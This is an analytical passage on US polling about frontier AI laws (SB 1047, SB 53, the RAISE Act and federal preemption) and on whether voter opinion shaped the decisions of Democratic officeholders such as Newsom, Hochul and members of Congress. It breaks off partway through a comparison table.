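Members' knowledge was patchy even of policies that directly affected their interests. The researchers listed nine of the Biden administration's policies affecting workers, such as aid to pension funds and higher pay standards on federal building projects. Members whose union sent news about the federal government at least monthly were unaware of one of the nine on average, while those who never got such news were unaware of three. This doesn't prove that the messages made the difference, because people who follow politics may also be more likely to notice and remember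 what their union sends them. But if about a fifth of members had not heard of a national policy on their own wages, far more had probably not heard of a position their union took on testing AI models in California.

SEIU's members were among the most likely to have heard about their union's endorsement of SB 1047. In the Harvard survey, only 15% said they never received information about state or local government, compared with 49% in the United Food and Commercial Workers, a union of grocery and meatpacking workers. More than half of SEIU's members also recalled at least one political request in 2024. The union could therefore have told many of its California members about the bill and asked them to call Newsom's office. But the survey had no questions about AI, and no published poll shows whether those members knew of the endorsement or agreed with it.

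## Whether voters would punish Democrats, and how much AI mattered to them

In two polls, about half of Democrats said they would reward a politician for supporting AI laws or punish one for blocking them. In July 2024, 47% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported SB 1047. In November 2025, 47% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who backed federal preemption, and the share was 61% when the question named Trump and other Republicans as the sponsors. These answers probably overstate the risk to politicians, because people are poor judges of how one issue would change their vote, and in June 2026 only 1% of voters called AI the country's biggest issue. Politicians could still have had reason to worry that an opponent might raise the subject at the next election.

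### Rewards for supporting SB 1047

The 2024 figure comes from AIPI's July survey, which the Future of Life Institute published. After a dozen questions about the bill, AIPI asked whether people would be more likely to vote for or against their state representative "in the next election" if that person had supported it. Among Democrats, 47% said they would be more likely to vote for the representative, 11% said against, and 42% said it would make no difference. Among Republicans, 30% said for and 25% said against. Among independents, 29% said for and 15% said against.

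A legislator who voted for SB 1047 therefore seemed to risk little with any group, but the likely reward was also small. In the same survey, 71% of Democrats supported the bill, so at least a third of those supporters wouldn't have been more likely to vote for someone who agreed with them. Most Democrats vote for the Democratic candidate anyway, so making them "more likely" to do so adds few votes. Independents have weaker party ties, but 56% of them said the bill would make no difference to their vote.

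AIPI asked only about a representative who supported the bill, so its poll doesn't show whether the same 47% of Democrats would have punished one who opposed it. Voters who credit a representative for supporting a bill may not hold opposition against one. Beacon Research's 2025 poll on the RAISE Act, as Matthew Shelter reported it, also lacked a question about a representative who opposed the bill.

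### The Demand Progress poll

A poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress did ask about electoral punishment. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters through web panels on 24 and 25 November 2025, when House Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on state AI laws into the defence bill. The margin of error was 2.4 points. Demand Progress opposed the ban and said it had led more than 250 groups against it and generated over 61,000 petition actions aimed at Congress.

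The table covers most of the questions that Tavern asked voters of every party. Each cell gives the percentage who chose the first answer, then the percentage who chose the second.

| Choice offered | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, or not enough | 78 to 6 | 81 to 9 | 74 to 7 | 81 to 4 |
| More worried about too little AI regulation, or too much | 68 to 21 | 71 to 20 | 62 to 24 | 71 to 20 |
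| More worried about too little regulation of business, or too much | 44 to 45 | 65 to 27 | 25 to 61 | 47 to 43 |
| New models must meet national safety standards, or companies decide | 86 to 7 | 87 to 6 | 82 to 9 | 88 to 5 |
| States should be allowed to make AI laws, or should not | 52 to 35 | 57 to 30 | 47 to 41 | 54 to 34 |
| Less likely to vote for a member of Congress who backed blocking state AI laws, or more likely | 46 to 30 | 47 to 28 | 40 to 35 | 49 to 25 |
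| Democrats should refuse a defence bill that blocks state AI laws, or pass it | 46 to 37 | 71 to 15 | 18 to 60 | 52 to 32 |
| Federal minimum that states can exceed, or a single national standard | 53 to 34 | 61 to 24 | 38 to 46 | 60 to 30 |

In Tavern's poll, Democrats wanted states to be free to make AI laws by 57% to 30%. The Institute for Family Studies found a wider gap that month, with Harris voters opposing a ban on such laws by 70% to 14%. Both sponsors disliked the ban, so the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. The Institute asked about using a military spending bill to "block" states, while Tavern offered two plain statements about what states should be allowed to do. With Tavern's wording, the share who took the industry's position was about twice as high.

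Tavern also asked about regulation of business in general. Republicans were far more likely to fear too much of it than too little, but most of them feared too little regulation of AI. Democrats answered the two questions similarly, with 65% and 71% fearing too little regulation. Many of them may have applied their usual view of companies to AI, which would make their answers weaker evidence that they care enough about AI for it to decide their vote.

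The choice between a federal minimum, which states could exceed, and a single national standard matters most for the 2026 bills. AIPI's June 2026 poll did not show whether Democrats who wanted states to regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation" would accept a single standard. Tavern had asked voters to choose between the two seven months earlier. Democrats preferred a minimum by 61% to 24%, and Republicans preferred a single standard by 46% to 38%. In its last question, Tavern told voters that some people thought blocking state regulation would make sense if a federal standard included transparency requirements for major AI companies, which is close to the bargain in the later FRONTIER Act. Democrats still wanted states to be able to add their own rules, by 64% to 22%.

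Those two questions came at the end of a long survey, after respondents had read several descriptions of the ban as a Republican policy that Democrats opposed, which would push Democrats towards the states' side. The number of respondents had also fallen, from 2,257 at the start to 1,529 on the first of the two questions and 1,468 on the second. Tavern's results don't include a reason for the fall, but people probably gave up partway through, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject. Even so, the lead for a federal minimum among Democrats was 37 points, which these problems can't easily explain.

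If Republicans insisted on the ban, 71% of Democrats wanted their party to refuse to support the defence bill. If the fight delayed the bill, 79% would mostly blame Republicans and 8% would mostly blame their own party. A Democrat in Congress who opposed the ban therefore risked little backlash from the party's own voters, even with military funding at stake.

### What changed when the question named Trump

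Tavern first asked everyone how they would react if "your member of Congress" supported a bill blocking states from passing AI laws. Among Democrats, 47% said they would be less likely to vote for that person, 28% said more likely and 24% weren't sure. Tavern then told people who called themselves Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the bill's main backers, and asked about "your Democratic member of Congress". This time 61% said they would be less likely to support the member and 15% said more likely.

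A partisan cue would produce this pattern, and Nancy Pelosi's and London Breed's names may have influenced Democrats on SB 1047 in the same way. In both cases, answers shifted towards the position a loyal Democrat might be expected to hold.

But this was not an experiment, and the cue was not the only difference between the two questions. The first let people say "much" or "somewhat" less likely, while the second offered only "less likely" and replaced "vote for" with "support". The second also gave the member's party, which might make Democratic respondents more forgiving or make the vote feel like a betrayal. Between the two questions, respondents also said whether Democratic leaders should oppose the bill, and 70% said yes. Some of them may have wanted to sound consistent when they answered the second question.

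The two results also cover different groups. The first covers everyone in Tavern's Democratic column, while the second question went only to respondents who answered "Democrat" when asked their party. The 14-point rise is too big to be sampling error, but without a randomly split sample nobody can tell how much of it Trump's name caused.

A primary is the more realistic threat to a Democrat in a safe seat, because in most general elections the alternative is a Republican, whose party was sponsoring the ban. In their next primary, 49% of these Democrats would be more likely to support a challenger to a member who backed the bill, 30% would be less likely and 22% weren't sure. The 49% is well below the 61% who were less likely to support the member. Some may have disliked the idea of a primary fight. Others may have misread the question, since "less likely" had just meant disapproval of the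 member and now meant support for the member, which would make the 49% too low.

Tavern also found that 57% of Democrats would think less of Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries if they supported the bill, while 22% would think more of them. But when the choice was between working hard to block the policy and working with the Trump administration on a compromise, 31% chose compromise.

Demand Progress released the poll on 5 December to pressure Jeffries, whom it accused of keeping quiet. The press release gives the 61% result and omits the 47% from the more neutral question. It also reports that 68% of "Independent voters" would be less likely to support a Democratic member who backed the bill, and that 79% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. But according to the full results, Tavern asked these last two questions only of people who had called themselves Democrats.

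The full results include a column for independents on those questions, which is presumably where the press release got its numbers. Tavern may have sorted people into columns by something other than how they described themselves, such as their party registration, in which case these "independents" were self-described Democrats. The totals are so close to the Democratic figures that this group must have been small, roughly one in eight of those asked, or about 90 people. Its margin of error would be at least 10 points. A better figure for independents comes from the question Tavern asked everyone, on which 49% of independents were less likely to vote for the member.

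### Why people misjudge their own votes

Pollsters often ask whether a fact about a politician would make people more or less likely to vote for them. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, collected nearly 200 questions about such changes from American polls in 2017 and 2018. The largest group concerned candidates' positions on policy. To answer accurately, a respondent has to compare how she would vote knowing the fact with how she would vote without knowing it. Many people seem to skip this comparison and use the question to express what they already think, which Graham and Coppock call response substitution.

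One of their tests used Tony Cornish, a former Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Few people outside his district would have heard of him. When the researchers asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. The researchers also randomly assigned people to read a description of Cornish with or without the accusation, then rate how likely they were to support him on a seven-point scale. Contrary to most respondents' direct answers, the accusation had almost no effect among Democrats, who wouldn't have voted for him anyway, and lowered his rating among Republicans by two points.

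Across ten such experiments, with Democrats and Republicans counted separately, the direct question pointed in the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons. Some of the true effects were close to zero, where the direction is partly luck, but a method that does no better than a coin toss can't measure an electoral penalty. (A later note, *Errata*, lists four corrections to the paper and says that none changes its conclusions.)

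Graham and Coppock recommend asking people how they would vote now and then how they would have voted without knowing a particular fact. They tried this on senators' votes on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, a close parallel to a vote on preemption. With the usual question, large majorities in both parties said their senator's vote had affected their choice. With the two-step version, the effect nearly vanished. No experiment checked this result, because voters already knew about Kavanaugh, but the smaller effect is much easier to believe. SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, found a similar difference after a new COVID variant emerged. When asked directly, 39% said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% under the two-step method.

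The Demand Progress results look like response substitution, in which people asked whether they would punish or reward a member mostly restate their opinion of the bill. On the plain questions, 57% of Democrats wanted states to be free to make AI laws, and 47% would punish a member who disagreed. After Trump's name appeared, 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill, and 61% would punish a member who supported it. The share ready to punish rose 14 points, and the share against the bill rose 13. The share ready to reward the member was also close to the share in favour of the bill, at 28% and 30% on the plain questions and 15% for both after Trump's name appeared.

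The results might look similar if people meant what they said, so the pattern isn't proof. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Graham and Coppock found that people claimed less change when they could first say how much they supported the candidate. Democrats in the Tavern poll could give their view of the bill first, but the poll hadn't asked how they would vote if there were no AI bill. The lack of an option to say the issue would make no difference probably mattered more. AIPI offered that option, and 42% of Democrats chose it. Tavern offered only "not sure" to people who didn't want to say more or less likely.

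### How many voters cared about AI

AI had low salience, meaning that voters gave it little importance compared with other issues. Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters from 4 to 8 December 2025, a week or two after the Demand Progress poll. When asked to pick the five most important subjects for the president and Congress, 57% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 7% chose AI. Navigator is a project of Democratic-leaning pollsters and strategists, who have no obvious reason to play down AI.

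Voters hardly noticed what Democrats in Congress were doing about AI either. Only 6% of voters, and 3% of Democratic voters, placed AI among the five subjects those Democrats were most focused on. This was just after a fight over the defence bill in which most of the party's members had a stake.

*Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) uses the same survey to show how voters can support AI regulation even when the issue matters little to them. Sixty-three percent of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more AI regulation. But only 23% of voters trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while a majority trusted neither or didn't know.

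Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck with surveys up to March 2026, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but shows that it had risen more in a year than any other issue. Economic worries were largely behind the rise. In March, 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 56% feared that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. Blue Rose warns that discussions of "policy specifics, timelines, regulation" miss what voters care about, and debate over a frontier AI bill is a discussion of that kind.

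By the summer, AI still ranked near the bottom when voters had to choose the biggest issue facing the country. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,012 likely voters, conducted from 11 to 14 June with a margin of error of 3.7 points. From a list of 16 issues, 1% named AI as the biggest and another 3% named it second, compared with 29% and 17% for the cost of living. But 62% opposed an AI data centre in their community, including the 44% of respondents who strongly opposed one, and 68% supported a law limiting AI to people over 16.

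AI looked more important in November 2026, when pollsters asked people who had just voted to rate issues one at a time. Over half called data centres a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is consistent with Echelon's 1%, because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the biggest. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

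Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* reports CNN Voter Poll figures for people who voted for a Democratic House candidate. Fewer than three in ten called AI data centres crucial to their vote, compared with 62% for corruption, 59% for the cost of living and 28% for immigration enforcement. So by late 2026 one part of the AI debate may have mattered to these voters about as much as immigration enforcement did. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act is about data centres. None of these polls measured the salience of frontier AI laws, which must have been lower than that of AI as a whole.

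The exit polls also illustrate how rarely such an opinion overrides party loyalty. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, and that most of them still voted for Republican candidates. Democrats who disliked preemption had at least as strong a reason to stay with their party, because Republicans were sponsoring it.

### Opinions that an opponent could use

Although AI has low salience for voters today, politicians also have to consider what voters might think by election day, after an opponent has spent money telling them how the politician voted. V. O. Key's *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) calls this latent opinion, meaning views that people don't yet hold firmly or act on but would if something brought the subject to their attention. A politician who expects that to happen may avoid the unpopular vote.

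R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that this fear is realistic only when voters notice a bad effect, connect it to a government action, and see their own representative's part in it. A governor's veto easily meets the last condition because one person signs it. Legislators can much more easily explain away a vote for a large defence bill that contains a ban on state AI laws, or a clause weakened in negotiations. The first condition is the hardest for frontier AI bills to meet. As long as no catastrophe happens, voters have no loss to blame on anyone and a challenger has to argue about a danger that may never arrive, though a serious accident would quickly change that.

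There is some evidence that attacks over AI can work. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 short political videos in survey experiments, measuring how much each raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI did better than those on other topics. The experiments didn't rely on people predicting their own reactions. But the sample script that Blue Rose prints is a promise of a new job for anyone who loses theirs to AI, funded by corporations and billionaires. It doesn't mention safety tests or biological weapons. The experiments also measured support for Democrats in general, so they can't show whether one Democrat could successfully attack another over AI in a primary.

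A legislator criticized for opposing SB 1047 could have pointed out that Pelosi and Breed opposed it too. A Democrat who backed Trump's preemption ban would have been siding with a Republican president and would have had few well-known Democrats to cite. So latent opinion was probably a bigger threat to Democrats who supported preemption than to those who opposed or weakened a state bill.

A small number of committed voters can also matter in a low-turnout primary. If 4% of voters put AI among their top two issues, as in Echelon's poll, and they all voted the same way, they could decide a close race. But people who care about AI want different things. Some fear for their jobs, some object to a nearby data centre, and others want the United States to build the technology faster. A challenger would have to unite several of these groups, and a frontier safety bill appeals directly to only some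 of them.

The threat also depends on which election comes next. Newsom could not run for a third term as governor, so California's voters had no direct way to punish him for vetoing SB 1047, but Democratic primary voters could if he ran for president. In June 2026, Echelon asked 515 Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents whom they would support for the 2028 nomination. Newsom had 14%, level with Pete Buttigieg and behind Kamala Harris at 20%. In a field that open, a rival would have an incentive to look for any unpopular decision in his record, including one that few voters were thinking about.

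## What Democratic officeholders did

In 2024, leading California Democrats opposed SB 1047 and Governor Newsom vetoed it, although most Democratic voters told pollsters they supported it. Over the next two years, Newsom and New York's Governor Hochul signed weaker frontier AI laws, and every Senate Democrat voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Democratic officeholders moved closer to what their voters said they wanted. But none of those who opposed or weakened a bill is known to have changed position because of a poll, and most of the decisions have simpler explanations.

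### The Democrats who opposed SB 1047

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Scott Wiener on 7 August 2024 that his bill would create "unnecessary risks for both the public and California's economy". CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, publicised her letter two days later. On 15 August, before the Assembly had voted on the bill, Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto it. Members of Congress seldom take sides on a state bill, and the eight admitted that their request was unusual, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

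Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reported their argument that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios while largely ignoring existing harms such as disinformation and deepfakes. They also saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

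In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, whose district included Palo Alto, argued that California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model online, so the bill would do little to prevent biological weapons (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. They based their views on 15 congressional hearings since 2019 and on talks with academics, civil society groups, companies, investors and federal agencies, and did not mention voters.

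AIPI's July poll, in which 71% of California Democrats supported the bill, had been public for about three weeks when the eight wrote to Newsom. They may not have seen it, but they also had little electoral reason to worry about it, because Eshoo and another signer, Tony Cárdenas, were retiring from Congress that winter and the other six held safe Democratic seats.

Industry pressure is easier to document. CalMatters (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed the bill. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented the part of California where many technology companies are based. They may have been protecting local employers, or may have found the companies' arguments convincing. They probably weren't following the opinion of the companies' employees, since a California State Senate press release claimed that tech workers supported the bill even more than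 other Californians did.

Business groups in turn used the Democrats' letters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna when it asked Newsom for a veto, and *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter organised by the free-market R Street Institute, cites all eight Democrats. An industry campaign is harder to dismiss as Republican or self-interested when eight Democrats have made the same argument.

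Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico had reported a possible electoral motive, since Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, saying her position had "nothing to do with elections". Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, repeated the theory and added another about her investments in AI companies, but gave no evidence for either. Even if the electoral theory were true, Pelosi would have been worried about a rival rather than voters' views on AI.

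San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, had the most reason to fear voters. She came out against the bill on 26 August, ten weeks before an election she lost, mainly over crime and homelessness. Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters* reports that she wanted more consultation and no "unnecessary bureaucracy", and that her office could not be reached to explain what bureaucracy she meant. She was in a close race, so she probably did not expect to lose votes by opposing a popular bill at that point.

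### How the legislature voted

The state Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024. In late August the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was closer than the final tally. KQED initially reported 41 votes in favour, the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-member chamber, and ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* described the bill as having "squeaked by". The other seven votes were probably added later, since Assembly members can add their votes once the outcome is settled.

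Democrats held 62 Assembly seats, and 46 of them voted for the bill, as did two Republicans. The other 16 Democrats voted no or didn't vote. A bill needs 41 votes however many members are present, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but attracts less attention. That makes it convenient for a Democrat caught between a popular bill and the companies opposing it. Some of those who didn't vote may have been absent for other reasons, and members don't have to explain an abstention.

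San Francisco's two Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted for the bill that Pelosi opposed. So did Marc Berman of Palo Alto, which Eshoo represented in Congress, and Ash Kalra of San Jose, which Lofgren represented. These politicians answered to many of the same voters, so local opinion can't explain the split. Their jobs offer a better explanation, since Lofgren and Eshoo worked on AI in Congress and wanted Congress to set the rules, while Assembly members had to work with Wiener, who also chaired the state Senate's budget committee.

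Wiener weakened the bill in August. The final version no longer let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, though it still allowed suits over imminent threats to public safety. It also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which most voters in AIPI's August poll wanted to keep. Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while the state had a large budget deficit.

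Both sides still acted as if legislators cared about polls. Wiener cited them in public, and the Chamber of Commerce promoted its own just before the final votes. Lobbyists evidently thought a poll could sway a few wavering members, or at least give them an excuse. But no Assembly member is known to have named a poll as the reason for a vote.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom had been hinting at doubts since May, when he warned against overregulation at a state event on AI. On 17 September he told a conference held by the software company Salesforce that the bill could have a "chilling effect". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him on California's lead in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He was on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's eldest child, according to the Los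 Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

In his veto message twelve days later, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He did not mention polls or voters' wishes.

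Supporters of the bill didn't believe Newsom. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that nobody had been campaigning for tougher rules on small models, and that the bill's opponents had demanded the opposite. A more charitable reading is that he wanted to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies build it. That approach makes sense for uses such as automated hiring, but it would do much less to stop a terrorist who adapts a powerful model, since he won't comply with California's rules on its use.

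The same article suggests that Newsom was returning political favours. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who reportedly lobbied against the bill, had donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had rallied other technology figures behind him. The donation shows that Conway had access to the governor, but not that he changed Newsom's mind, and Newsom was openly enthusiastic about the industry. Union leaders, some of whom backed the bill, had less success with Newsom. "His favorite word is 'innovation'," said Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labour federation.

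Voter opinion may have influenced how Newsom explained the veto. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and promised to work on another bill. He also signed 17 other AI bills that year, on subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content, which worried voters more than biological weapons did. He would have had less reason to do this if he had thought voters opposed regulation or didn't care about it, though he may also have believed in it himself.

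The legislature did not try to override Newsom's veto. It would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that the issue belonged "at the federal level", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*.

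### Why Newsom signed SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53. Voters' opinions can't easily explain the difference, because general support for AI rules was high in both years and nobody seems to have published a poll on SB 53 itself.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 can't fully explain it either, because SB 53 also singles out large models. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047. A small, specialised model could be just as dangerous under either bill. It seems more likely that Newsom cared more about what SB 1047 would have required of the companies it covered than about model size, though he could have changed his mind about size.

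SB 53 required much less of AI companies, and legislators narrowed it further in the final weeks before it passed. They removed the planned outside audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, Transformer reported. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

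Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company already did the kind of testing and disclosure the bill required, and that he had found the tests in SB 1047 too rigid. Large business and technology groups remained opposed. But Newsom could now sign a frontier AI law that one of California's leading AI companies supported and that exposed none of them to new lawsuits over harm.

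The expert group Newsom appointed after the veto also made it easier for him to sign SB 53. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Yet the group's final report of June 2025 recommended a "trust, but verify" approach and, in Transformer's view, mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, apart from liability. Wiener modelled SB 53 on the report, so a veto would have been awkward for Newsom, who had commissioned the advice.

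In their August 2024 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo said they would support three parts of SB 1047 that later appeared in SB 53: the public computing cluster, whistleblower protections and public reporting by developers. MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that, after the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 and urged them to pursue in Congress the parts they liked. California acted before Congress did, and the law it passed was close to what these opponents had said they could accept.

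Newsom's presidential ambitions could have pushed him toward either signing or vetoing the bill. Before he signed, Transformer suggested that standing up to technology companies might raise his national profile, since most California Democrats didn't trust AI developers to regulate themselves. But it also quoted Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, as saying that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry." A modest law that one large company had endorsed served both his profile and his fundraising. Voters could most plausibly have influenced the signature through these ambitions, but Newsom had similar ambitions when he vetoed SB 1047, so they can't explain his change of position unless the new bill's narrower scope also mattered.

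### Hochul and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul still had more bargaining power, because New York legislators almost never override a governor. Governors there often agree to sign a bill only if legislative leaders promise to amend it the following year, and Hochul used that practice to ask them to replace most of the text with that of California's law.

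The bill's sponsors, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave up the ban on risky releases but kept a few terms stricter than California's. The deal also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers.

Groups lobbied both for and against the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, told legislators in June that the bill was unworkable. By November, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had picked Bores as its first target in the 2026 elections. In December, more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes.

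Hochul's knowledge of public opinion is the easiest to document of any governor's, because supporters had quoted her the poll showing 84% in favour. She was also up for re-election in 2026, and her own lieutenant governor, Antonio Delgado, was challenging her in the Democratic primary when she signed the bill. But she did not reverse a public position. Public opinion may have made a veto look risky, but she still removed the bill's strongest provision.

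Trump may have influenced Hochul's decision as much as voters did. She signed the bill just over a week after his executive order against state AI laws, when a veto would have looked like giving in to him. She presented the law as a common standard with California while the federal government failed to act, which also gave her a way to justify copying California's weaker text.

### Democrats and preemption

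All 47 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium from the budget bill on 1 July 2025, in line with the 65% of Harris voters who had opposed a ban. They gave up nothing by doing so, because they already opposed the budget bill and removing one clause did not commit them to supporting the rest. The 99 to 1 margin also overstates how firmly senators opposed preemption, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer, voted to remove it once he had lost. Maria Cantwell's work on the amendment with the Republican Marsha Blackburn is better evidence of conviction, since Cantwell represents Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon.

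Opposition to Trump and the Republicans explains the Democrats' unity at least as well as public opinion does. In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo argued that states should leave frontier AI to Congress, even though they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against preemption. The argument for leaving AI to Congress was less attractive to Democrats once Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and offered no safety rules in return for preemption.

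Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was more cautious when Republican leaders tried to add a ban to the defence bill that autumn. On 1 December 2025 he took no position, saying the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". Demand Progress publicised the remark four days later, along with its poll on punishing Democrats who supported preemption, so the poll can't have influenced what he said.

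Jeffries may have been waiting for legislative text, or keeping his options open in negotiations over a large bill. He was also trying to win a House majority in 2026, and the AI industry's new political funds gave him a reason not to antagonize it. Republican leaders dropped the ban within days, so he never had to take a position. His silence is weak evidence of his views, but it suggests that the party's voters were not pressing him hard enough to make opposition the obvious choice.

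Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was the most prominent Democrat to favour preemption. In May 2024 he signed Colorado's AI Act, which deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems, but wrote that he had reservations and urged Congress to replace state rules with national ones. In 2025 his office backed a moratorium of several years on state AI laws to give Congress time to act. Polis could not run for governor again in 2026, so Colorado's Democrats had little power over him. He had also held the same view before anyone polled on the moratorium.

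Lori Trahan's position changed the most. In June 2026, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte released their draft freeze on state AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project published its poll of her constituents the same day, and the group's director, Sacha Haworth, complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

The narrower FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, still overrode state laws on catastrophic risk but spared the child safety laws that Trahan's constituents most wanted to protect. One would expect this if Trahan had paid attention to the poll, but advocacy groups and state lawmakers had made similar complaints, and she is not known to have mentioned it.

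Two other Democrats joined Trahan in sponsoring the bill. But she adopted a federal floor, the principle Haworth had defended, only in November, after the elections. If she had feared being punished in 2026, she would have adopted it earlier. Bargaining explains the timing better. While Democrats were in the minority, Trahan needed Republican partners to pass anything, and they probably demanded preemption in return. Once Democrats had won both chambers, she could concede less. The party's voters may still have influenced which bill she preferred.

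### How often policy matches opinion

State governments often fail to do what most of their voters want, so a mismatch on AI is not unusual. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies in areas such as abortion, health care and law enforcement. States where a policy was more popular were more likely to have it, but state law matched the majority's view only about half the time. Law and majority opinion matched more often on prominent issues and in states with professional legislatures. California and New York have two of the country's most professional legislatures, but few voters were paying attention to frontier AI.

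Lax and Phillips counted a policy as either present or absent, which fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act badly because both states passed a frontier AI law without some of the rules that had polled well. Gabor Simonovits, Andrew Guess and Jonathan Nagler studied this kind of partial success in *Responsiveness without Representation* (2019). They used the minimum wage because they could measure both opinion and policy in dollars. States whose residents wanted a higher minimum generally had one, but in every state it was lower than residents wanted, by about two dollars on average. The frontier AI laws may be similar, but no poll asked voters how strict the laws should be on a comparable scale.

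Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018) offers some support for the idea that voters influenced Newsom over time. They studied eight decades of state policy and found that it followed opinion gradually, and that much of the change came from incumbents adapting rather than from one party replacing the other. A veto followed by a weaker law a year later fits that pattern. But Caughey and Warshaw measured broad liberal or conservative opinion, which changes slowly, whereas many respondents formed their opinions on SB 1047 during the interview.

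The table compares each decision with the closest available measure of opinion. In four cases the officeholders did what most of these voters wanted, in four they did the opposite, and the other two are mixed or unclear. This rate of agreement is close to the one Lax and Phillips found, although ten related decisions are too few for a real comparison. No case is marked "shown" in the last column, because that would require evidence that the politician knew of the opinion, feared a penalty and changed course.

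| Decision | Closest measure of opinion | Did the act agree with it? | Voters' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight House Democrats, Pelosi and Breed oppose SB 1047, August 2024 | 71% of California Democrats for the bill in July | No | Unlikely |
| California's legislature passes SB 1047, August 2024 | 72% of California Democrats for the bill in August | Yes, after weakening it | Possible |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | 68% of California Democrats for the bill, or 61% after arguments from both sides | No | Unlikely on the veto, possible on his promise of another bill |
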